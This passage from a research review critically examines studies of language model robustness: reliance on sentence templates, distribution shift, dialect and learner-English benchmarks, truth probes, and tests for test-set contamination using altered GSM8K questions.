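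Shaib and colleagues tested whether models can acquire this habit by fine-tuning OLMo-2, an open model, at three sizes. The 21,606 training examples covered 17 kinds of fact from Wikipedia, such as a place's country, a person's occupation or a work's genre. Each kind had its own sentence pattern. The pattern for countries was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The researchers kept the wording neutral so that phrases like "located in" could not reveal the kind of fact.

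They then tested the models on each kind of fact in its own pattern (in-domain) and in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact (cross-domain). The table shows the instruction-tuned models' share of correct answers, with the in-domain result first.

| Model size | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
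| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the same facts appeared in another domain's pattern. The base models had similar drops, and the average over all six models was 0.51. Neither size nor instruction tuning prevented these drops, although larger models did better on paraphrases of a fact's own sentence.

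This is good evidence that training can tie answers to the form of a sentence, because the researchers decided in advance which form went with which facts. But the drop measures how strongly the form steers the answer, not how often the model makes a real mistake. In one published example, the model had to complete "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The expected answer was "Spain", but the sentence used the pattern for categories, and the model answered "province". The wording was neutral, so only the pattern indicated which fact was wanted, and "province" fits the sentence at least as well as "Spain".

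The high antonym scores also don't show that syntax overrides meaning, which is what Shaib and colleagues conclude from them. In the antonym version of the country sentence, a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" a country. Lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

The disfluent scores are a more serious problem for an explanation based only on parts of speech. The disfluent version of the country sentence, "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original. If that sequence were enough, the 13-billion-parameter model should have scored far above 0.13. The exact, synonym and antonym versions share small words such as "is" and "a", which the disfluent version replaces, so the models may have learned a frame made of these words rather than an abstract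 grammatical pattern.

The experiment was also an extreme case because it used only one sentence pattern for each kind of fact. Ordinary training data contain many ways to state the same fact, so the association should be weaker.

### Whether deployed models rely on sentence patterns

The argument that models already in use have this fault depends on four claims:

1. Their training data tie certain sentence patterns to certain subjects.
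2. Models can learn such ties.
3. A model that has learned one will do well in the usual pattern, even on nonsense, and worse in other patterns.
4. Deployed models produce these results.

The fine-tuning experiment supports the claim that models can learn to associate sentence patterns with a subject, with the reservation about small words. The claim about training data holds for FlanV2, a collection of instruction tasks that formats each task's examples with a fixed set of templates. OLMo-2's training data include part of FlanV2. But the templates also tie particular words to each task, so a model trained on them could learn to associate the task with either those words or the sentence patterns.

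To test deployed models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2 tasks that included Sentiment140 (judging the sentiment of short posts) and e-SNLI (inference). They did not know how often each pattern had appeared with each task in training, so they sorted the prompts by the model's own results. They put each example into every available template with its exact wording. They counted a combination as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. They left out examples that the model answered correctly in every template and then scored the other four versions.

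| Model | Task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Sentiment | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sentiment | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Sentiment | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Sentiment | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
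| OLMo-2 7B | Inference | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Inference | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.58 → 0.41 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Inference | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Inference | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

Part of the gap between the in-domain and cross-domain scores comes from sorting the prompts by whether the model answered them correctly. Suppose a model ignores sentence patterns and, in any wording, has a 90% chance of answering an easy example correctly and a 30% chance of answering a hard one correctly. If half of the examples are easy, three quarters of its correct answers will be on easy examples, but only one eighth of its wrong ones. On the synonym versions, the "in-domain" prompts would then score 75% and the "cross-domain" ones 37.5%. Leaving out the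 examples the model got right in all five templates would still leave a gap of about 23 points. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it didn't use the model's answers to decide which pattern belonged to which facts.

Another result in the table counts against sentence patterns as the main cause. The cross-domain prompts include only those that the model got wrong in their exact wording. The synonym version keeps the same pattern and changes only words, but OLMo-2 got 48% of these prompts right on the sentiment task. Some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses among three labels, but for the rest, the pattern alone cannot have caused the original failure.

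OLMo-2 is also the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks. If it relied on syntax, it should score high in-domain on antonym and disfluent prompts. It scored 0.46 and 0.15 respectively on sentiment, and 0.35 and 0.33 on inference, where guessing would give about 0.33. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, these results look more like a link between words and subjects than one between syntax and subjects.

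The antonym scores are hard to interpret. One prompt asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a post labelled positive, but the answer scored as correct was still "positive". GPT-4o-mini answered "neutral" to one such question, which was correct as the question was worded but did not match the answer key.

The sentiment tests also seem to have been very small. GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores are all multiples of one eighth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests groups of eight and nine prompts. Its drop from 1.00 to 0.44 on synonyms, the largest in the table, would then be from 8 out of 8 to 4 out of 9. If the five wrong answers were distributed at random among the 17 prompts, all of them would land in the group of nine about 2% of the time, which is weak evidence when the table contains 32 comparisons.

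Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2, so they can't trace a drop in accuracy to a pattern in the training data. They tested no reasoning models. They plan to examine such models and possible remedies, such as more varied sentence patterns in training, according to *Marzyeh research*, an MIT page about the study.

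Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the inference task barely changed between the two groups of prompts, which Shaib and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had memorised entities. A model that had memorised its answers should score high on all versions, but Llama scored 0.53 on antonyms and 0.60 on disfluent prompts, compared with 0.84 on synonyms and 0.72 on paraphrases. A model that has learned the task would be expected to score higher on the versions that keep the meaning, as Llama did. Its result also shows that sorting prompts by the model's own answers doesn't always create a gap between the groups. A gap appears only if some examples or templates are consistently harder for the model, for whatever reason.

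Shaib and colleagues also report that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend on the request's sentence pattern.

### Evidence from other studies

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It traced unwanted habits in Tülu 3 to particular parts of the model's training data. Tülu 3 is a tuned version of Llama 3.1, and its developers published all of its post-training data.

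About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to correct false claims about inventions. For instance, the right reply to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" was that he did not. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues found that models were less likely to reject true claims when trained on fewer examples that rejected false claims, or on more that correctly answered questions about true ones. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

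This is stronger evidence about real training data than the FlanV2 test, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But it does not isolate the effect of grammar, because the questions share the words "When did" and "invent" as well as a sentence pattern.

In another test, Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which did not have Tülu 3's training, showed only minor changes on the same questions, so the new style probably did not make them much harder. Tülu 3 seems to have lost accuracy because it skipped the written reasoning.

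Newer closed models make similar errors. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues found such cases with a program that searches for failures, so the cases don't show how often ordinary users would see one. Outsiders also can't check these models' training data for the cause.

In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) argue that unfamiliar sentence structure causes many of language models' errors in school mathematics. They tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question a model got wrong, they found a question with similar grammar that it had got right, and had Llama 3 rewrite the failed question in that form. Mistral-7B then answered 151 more GSM8K questions correctly, which raised its reported accuracy from 48.3% to 59.7%.

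The selection problem in this design is the reverse of the one in the FlanV2 test. Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the questions a model had got wrong and added the recovered ones to its score, so accuracy could not fall. The 151 recovered questions are 22% of Mistral's errors, and any rewording would probably have recovered some of them. A fair test would also rewrite the questions the model got right and compare familiar sentence forms with arbitrary ones.

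They also found that the GSM8K questions each model got wrong were grammatically more complex on average. But their complexity score includes the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so it rises with the length of the problem. Longer problems often need more steps, which could explain the errors even if grammar had no effect.

Other work finds that models rely too little on sentence structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared sentences that had the same structure and differed only in how plausible their meaning was. As the sentences became more complex, models relied more on plausibility, with accuracy gaps of over 25 points. This is compatible with the results on sentence patterns because a model can use a sentence's form to guess its topic and still fail to work out who did what to whom.

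## Distribution shift, or inputs unlike the training data

A model that links sentence patterns with subjects does well as long as the same links hold in new text. When new text differs from the training text, the difference is called a distribution shift. Statisticians describe a collection of questions by how often each input x occurs, P(x), and how likely each answer y is to be correct for that input, P(y | x). A distribution shift can change either one.

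In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), does not. For example, a model trained on textbooks may receive questions typed by worried patients, but the medical facts, such as that the pancreas releases insulin, stay the same. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. The answer to "How many planets orbit the Sun?" changed from nine to eight in 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto. A model that still answers nine has outdated training data, which is a different fault from failing to understand an unfamiliar phrasing.

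A perturbation changes one input, and the tester can compare the new version with the original. Distribution shift is a property of a whole collection of inputs, which may have no originals. One misspelled question is not a shift, because training data contain many misspellings. If a tester rewrites every question in a benchmark in Singaporean English, each rewrite is a perturbation, and together they produce a covariate shift.

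Some shifts mix the two kinds. In many dialects, "I didn't see nobody" means that the speaker saw nobody, but a reader who takes the two negatives to cancel out concludes that the speaker saw somebody. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* that people can misread such sentences too.

### Whether a text is unfamiliar to the model

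Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on. Most language model developers do not publish those data. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), the size of the training corpora alone makes it hard to determine what they do not contain. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that a model may have been trained on supposedly new test data at an earlier stage. Researchers therefore use three substitutes for directly checking whether an input is out of distribution.

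The simplest test inputs of this kind are texts published after the model's training cutoff. *LUNA* (2023) warns that such test sets soon go out of date, because newer models train on later text. The model has probably not seen these texts, but it may have trained on similar ones. A report of yesterday's football match, for example, resembles thousands of older reports and differs mostly in its facts.

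Another substitute is perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)]

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.25. Unfamiliar phrasing raises perplexity, but so do rare names and surprising claims. Models with different tokenizers average over different tokens, so their perplexities are not directly comparable.

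An instruction-tuned model has more than one training distribution, so a text can be common on the web but unlike anything in the tuning data. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) treats the pretrained model as an estimate of human language in general, and therefore as a stand-in for text outside the narrower fine-tuning data.

Researchers can search the training data of models such as OLMo directly because it is public. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) counted how often each six-token sequence in a set of statements appeared in OLMo's training data. Across 12 versions of one dataset, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity. This supports using perplexity as a rough measure of how closely a whole dataset resembles the training data, but not how closely an individual statement does.

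The search finds only exact matches, so a typo in the middle of a sentence can keep six sequences from matching, even if the training data contain the same fact thousands of times in other words.

### Whether models still separate true from false statements

Earlier work found that probes trained on a model's internal activations can often distinguish true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues used perplexity to study whether these signals of truth persist when the phrasing is unfamiliar. If the signals weaken, that could help explain why a model's answers change with the phrasing.

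The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets of statements. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a low score cannot be due only to a probe trained on clean text failing to transfer. They also asked each model directly whether a statement was correct and recorded the probability of its answer.

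Haller and colleagues scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On simple unaltered statements, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with every method. They then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements are separated less well as the text becomes less familiar. The table gives slopes with standard errors in brackets.

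| Model | Probe, simple statements | Probe, MMLU | Model's own answer, simple statements | Model's own answer, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.29) | −0.08 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.32) |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.68) | −0.19 (0.08) | 0.04 (0.27) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 (0.07) | −1.76 (0.56) | −0.64 (0.09) | −1.95 (0.61) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 (0.34) | −5.30 (1.54) | −0.37 (0.05) | −0.92 (0.35) |
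| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 (0.20) | −1.20 (0.85) | −0.70 (0.13) | −1.08 (0.72) |

The signals clearly weakened in the Llama models. Haller and colleagues say the signals weaken regardless of the model, but the slopes for Gemma 3 4B are all within about 1.5 standard errors of zero.

The slopes' sizes are also hard to compare. The paper calls them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor cannot fall below −1, and several of these do. If the 70-billion-parameter model's perplexities cover a narrower range, the same loss of AUC would give it a steeper slope. It is therefore uncertain whether the largest model has the most fragile signals, especially since its own answers on simple statements held up better than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

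The slopes were about as steep on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly as on the full set, so a right answer did not guarantee a stable signal. Sociology and marketing statements stayed fairly easy to separate, while world history statements became much harder to separate. Subjects that started with lower perplexity were not reliably more stable. Translation barely raised perplexity but did more damage than that small rise would predict, though some of the damage may come from errors by the translation program.

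A model may still have the knowledge when its probe score drops. The probes read only the last token of each statement, at a layer chosen for its performance on the original wording, so the signal could have moved to another token or layer in the altered versions. No one measured how well people judge statements with a stray punctuation mark every five characters. The experiment gives good evidence that one usual signal of whether a statement is true becomes harder to read in several models, but weaker evidence that this causes their wrong answers.

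### Harder questions or a less robust model

Questions about unfamiliar text may be harder in themselves, as reworded questions may be. Testing people on both the original and the new questions helps to find out. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did this for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They collected new questions by the original procedure, but used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews instead of Wikipedia passages. They tested over 100 models and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

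| Source of passages | Mean drop in models' F1 | Drop in people's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The models scored only 1.5 points lower on average on a new set of Wikipedia passages, so the collection procedure cannot explain the large drops. The best model, XLNet, matched the human testers at 95.1 on the original questions, but on Amazon reviews it fell to 81.7 while they fell to 92.1. Differences in answer type or required reasoning explained little of the models' losses.

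These models are much older than today's assistants, and developers trained them for this one task. A current model's training data probably includes many forum posts and product reviews, so the same questions may not be a distribution shift for it. The human comparison is still useful in specialised fields, as in the triage study described earlier, where clinicians judged the altered cases.

Without people, a tester can at least compare scores on the same questions before and after a change. Pan and colleagues used a program to apply the grammar rules of six varieties of English to three benchmarks. The rules for Chicano English changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.4% on the changed questions, against 71.5% on the full set in standard English. The paper reports the 6.1-point difference as the effect of the dialect, but it could partly come from comparing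 different sets of questions.

The paper's other results show that this is too high. Of the changed questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in standard English, it still got 95.2% right in the dialect. Its standard English accuracy on all the changed questions was therefore at most 65.4/0.952, or 68.7%, so the dialect lowered its accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The rest of the gap arose because the changed questions were harder even in standard English.

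### Effective robustness

Models with different starting scores need another correction. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on standard images predicted accuracy on shifted images very closely. They defined effective robustness as the part of a model's shifted accuracy that this trend does not predict:

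effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from the original score

The prediction comes from a trend line fitted to many ordinary models. In this invented example, the predicted score is 1.5 × the original score − 55.

| | Original score | Shifted score | Drop | Predicted shifted score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 77 | 13 | 80 | −3 |
| Model B | 70 | 54 | 16 | 50 | +4 |

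Model B loses more points but is the more robust of the two by this measure. Models that start at 70 typically lose 20 points under this shift, while models that start at 90 typically lose 10. Miller and colleagues found a real trend line of this shape between SQuAD and the Amazon questions. Its slope was 1.36, so weaker models tended to lose more points.

High effective robustness does not make a model the better choice, since Model A is still far more accurate on the shifted questions. Taori and colleagues found a similar conflict in classifiers trained to resist adversarial edits. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the trend, but the training lowered the accuracy of one common type of classifier under the shift by 8.5 points on average.

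The method is harder to apply to language models because their training data differ and are mostly secret, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 classifiers trained on the same set of images. A language model may score above the line because its developers happened to include the "shifted" kind of text in its training data. That helps users who write such text, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle other kinds.

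### Dialects and learner English

Pan and colleagues report accuracy drops of up to about 20% for dialects, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Because accuracy on these questions starts at 100%, chance and near-ties can only lower it. The table compares these drops with the drops on all the changed questions, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Variety | Drop, all changed questions | Drop, originally right answers only |
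|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | Singaporean | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Gemma 2B, BoolQ | Singaporean | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | Singaporean | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | African American | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | African American | 2.3 | 7.7 |

Gemma's largest loss disappears when all the questions count. It scored 34.1% on MMLU in both varieties, so about 7% of its answers went from right to wrong and about as many went the other way. That is real instability in a model not far above guessing, but its average accuracy did not suffer. (BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google.)

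The dialect versions had higher perplexity under a model trained on public web text. Singaporean English had the largest increase in perplexity and the largest overall losses in accuracy. But the rewriting program is designed to overuse uncommon dialect features, so the text may be stranger than what speakers write. *EnDive* (2025), which also used translated questions, found drops of similar size. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.75% to 88.33% in African American English.

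Other studies report much larger effects. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), converting MMLU questions to African American English lowered accuracy by an average of 15.5% in the social sciences and 18.2% in the humanities. This study used different models and methods from Pan and colleagues, so the dialect cannot explain the whole gap in results.

In the strongest dialect test, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning questions. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* presents the resulting benchmark, *ReDial*. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information was missing. Average accuracy across 13 models fell from 59.7% on the original questions to 52.9% on the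 rewrites. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B (McNemar's test, corrected for multiple tests). Artificial edits and inserted dialect features lowered scores less than the speakers' rewrites did.

The paper does not report effective robustness, but it can be calculated from a trend line through the 13 models. The table shows six of those models.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Drop | Effective robustness |
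|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | +3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.7 | 21.4 | 8.3 | −0.6 |

The line has a slope of about 1.03, so strong and weak models lost similar amounts on average. The correction hardly changes how the models rank by raw drop here.

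The contrast between o1, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o comes from the 240 planning problems, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in dialect. On the other 976 questions, each model lost a net 28 correct answers. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its accuracy on the planning problems fell by 10 percentage points instead of 47. Written reasoning seems to have helped with planning problems in dialect, but these results do not show that o1 handles the dialect better in general.

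Learner English produced the largest reported drops. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite six benchmarks in 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English (ten first languages, each at two skill levels). Across seven models, accuracy fell by up to 12.5% for dialects and up to 46.3% for learner English.

Some of the rewrites may have damaged the questions. One published example begins "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert". After the program removed plurals and prepositions, it read "Joe has twice many car Robert", and the later part of the problem lost similar words. A second model had to confirm that each edit preserved the meaning, but a person might still struggle to set up the right equation. Without people's scores on the same questions, it is impossible to tell how much of the 46.3% comes from a weakness of the models and how much from harder problems.

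Learners also make typing errors. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) applied Lee and colleagues' rewrites and realistic keyboard errors to the same questions. The combination often lowered accuracy more than either change alone, but usually by less than the sum of the two separate drops. Adding the drops from separate tests would therefore tend to overstate the harm to learners who also mistype.

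### Real users' requests

Benchmark questions differ from what people ask assistants in practice. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took Chinese writing requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English at four levels of skill in content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). In September 2026 they reported how 34 open-weight models responded to 5,000 of these translations. Another model, which also saw a faithful translation of each request, rated the responses out of five.

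Response quality was 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each extra level of writing skill in the request, depending on the skill. It was about 0.21 points higher for each tenfold increase in model size, so one level of skill could matter as much as a considerable difference in size. The models copied few spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses, but requests with poorer vocabulary and organization tended to get responses with the same weaknesses.

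Content had one of the largest effects on quality, but its effect is the hardest to interpret. For the lowest level, the translating model was instructed to make the ideas vague, off-topic or insufficient, so responses may be worse because the requests contain less information. Zhou and colleagues found little association between the skill levels and how well the translations preserved meaning, and people rated 100 translations at 4.13 out of 5 on average. But a translation can keep a request's general intent and still lose a detail needed for a good response.

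Mechanics had the other large effect, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities. Zhou and colleagues also paired requests with similar meanings and compared responses to translations that showed different levels of skill. Better mechanics again went with better responses, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The automatic ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.55, so small differences between the skills are uncertain.

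*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) avoids the problem of artificial rewrites by using social media text that people wrote in their own dialect. It paired this text with machine-made standard English versions, which three native speakers helped to check. All six open-weight models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English. The study measured which wording a model prefers, so it does not show how often the model would misunderstand the user or give a wrong answer.

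## Altered test questions as evidence of memorisation

Contamination is the opposite of a distribution shift because the model has already trained on the test items, so a high score may reflect recall. Researchers can rarely search the training data for copies, so they often test for contamination by altering the items and checking whether the score falls.

Altering a test question, unlike rewording it, changes the correct answer. For example, the answer to "Ana buys 3 pens at £2 each. How much does she pay?" is still £6 if "buys" becomes "purchases". A tester can alter the question by changing a number (7 pens cost £14), a condition (with one of the 3 pens free, she pays £4) or the instruction (in pence, the answer is 600). A model that has memorised "£6" and answers from memory can still get the reworded question right, but it will get all three altered ones wrong.

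The argument from a lower score to memorisation needs four claims:

1. The altered items are as hard as the originals.
2. The model scores lower on the altered items.
3. The drop is larger than chance would produce.
4. A model that had never seen the originals would not show the same drop.

Studies often don't state the last claim. It can be false even when the new items are no harder for people. For example, a program that fills in numbers can produce odd questions that would cause errors in any model sensitive to unfamiliar text.

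### School mathematics with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a range and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled each template 50 times to produce 50 altered versions of the 100-question test. They checked ten samples per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

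Of 25 models tested with eight worked examples in the prompt, 22 scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals. The table shows seven of these models. The last column gives the drop divided by the standard deviation across the 50 altered versions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions, mean | Standard deviation | Drop in standard deviations |
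|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also concluded, much more broadly, that these models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

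Scores fell more when the numbers in a question changed than when only the names did. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because a memorised answer is still correct if Ana becomes Maria but usually wrong if the numbers change. Ordinary arithmetic errors would also produce it if the new numbers were harder to calculate with.

### Whether the drop exceeds chance

To test for significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 altered scores with the original score and treated the original score as having no error. For Gemma 2 9B, that average has a standard error of only 3.0/√50, or 0.4 points, so even a one-point drop would look significant. But the original score comes from one version of each question, and the model could easily have scored a few points higher or lower on another version.

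In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) re-analysed the published scores with a test that allows for error in both the original and altered scores. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three models scored significantly lower on the altered questions and one, the base version of Llama 3 8B, scored significantly higher. The Llama result and one of the three drops, for the base version of Gemma 7B, may be due to copying errors in the published table. Each of these base models has the same altered score as its tuned version, although the original scores differ by 13 and 17 points.

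They then tested for a decline across one model from each of seven families. The evidence was weak, with a p-value of 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that scores varied between the 50 versions. Ivanova and colleagues replied that such variation is expected by chance. If a model has a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Gemma's scores varied less than that.

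In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a model which truly understood a question would get every version of it right, so the re-analysis should not start by assuming a fixed chance of success. They compare such a model to a student who always solves school problems and always fails harder ones, and whose score would therefore not vary. They accept that their results are not significant under the re-analysis's assumptions.

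The student example is a fair objection to treating all questions as equally difficult, and it helps explain why Gemma's scores varied by less than 4.1 points. But a model can fall short of this ideal reasoner without having memorised anything. The last column of the table avoids the dispute because it shows only whether the original questions look like one more version from the same templates. They do for GPT-4o and Llama, but not for Phi-2, Mistral and Gemma.

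Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and recorded the result for every question. That let them give each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline for the template + β × (1 if altered, 0 if original)

When each model was analysed separately, the coefficient β was significant for 8 of the 20, including Gemma 2 9B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests, so the altered questions are harder for some of these models, but the result does not support a claim about language models in general. More models show an effect here than in the earlier re-analysis, possibly because taking account of the shared templates makes real differences easier to detect.

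### Larger numbers

The altered questions also tend to contain larger numbers. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the published template for altering it allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it could never produce the original question.

They estimated the effect of larger numbers on two models by testing them on plain additions of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate uses a single template, so it shows that larger numbers could explain a drop, but not how much of the average drop they explain.

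Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the shift towards larger numbers affects the whole dataset. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms. The toy problem's 31, 8, 9 and 62 give a total of 5.1, while an altered version with 70, 60, 50 and 300 gives 7.8. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

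Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that arithmetic errors explain much of the drop in accuracy on altered questions. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the altered questions. For an answer that needs three calculations, that gap would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points (0.989³ − 0.983³), far less than Gemma's 7.9-point drop. Długosz and colleagues likewise found that Gemma was at least partly insensitive to larger numbers. Arithmetic is therefore a poor explanation for Gemma's drop, though a good one for some other models.

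Counting only arithmetic errors may understate the effect of large numbers. Earlier work that Długosz and colleagues cite found that large numbers can also disrupt a model's choice of steps, even when a separate program does the calculations. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a newer benchmark that varies the numbers at six levels, so researchers can measure the effect of size directly.

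Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training for the difference between original and altered questions in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model. But when they rewrote the worked examples in the prompt, the difference was no longer significant for either model. The test questions had not changed, so a model that recognised the originals should still have done better on them. Perhaps recall depends on the whole familiar prompt, including its standard worked examples. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could also be the cause.

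### Irrelevant clauses

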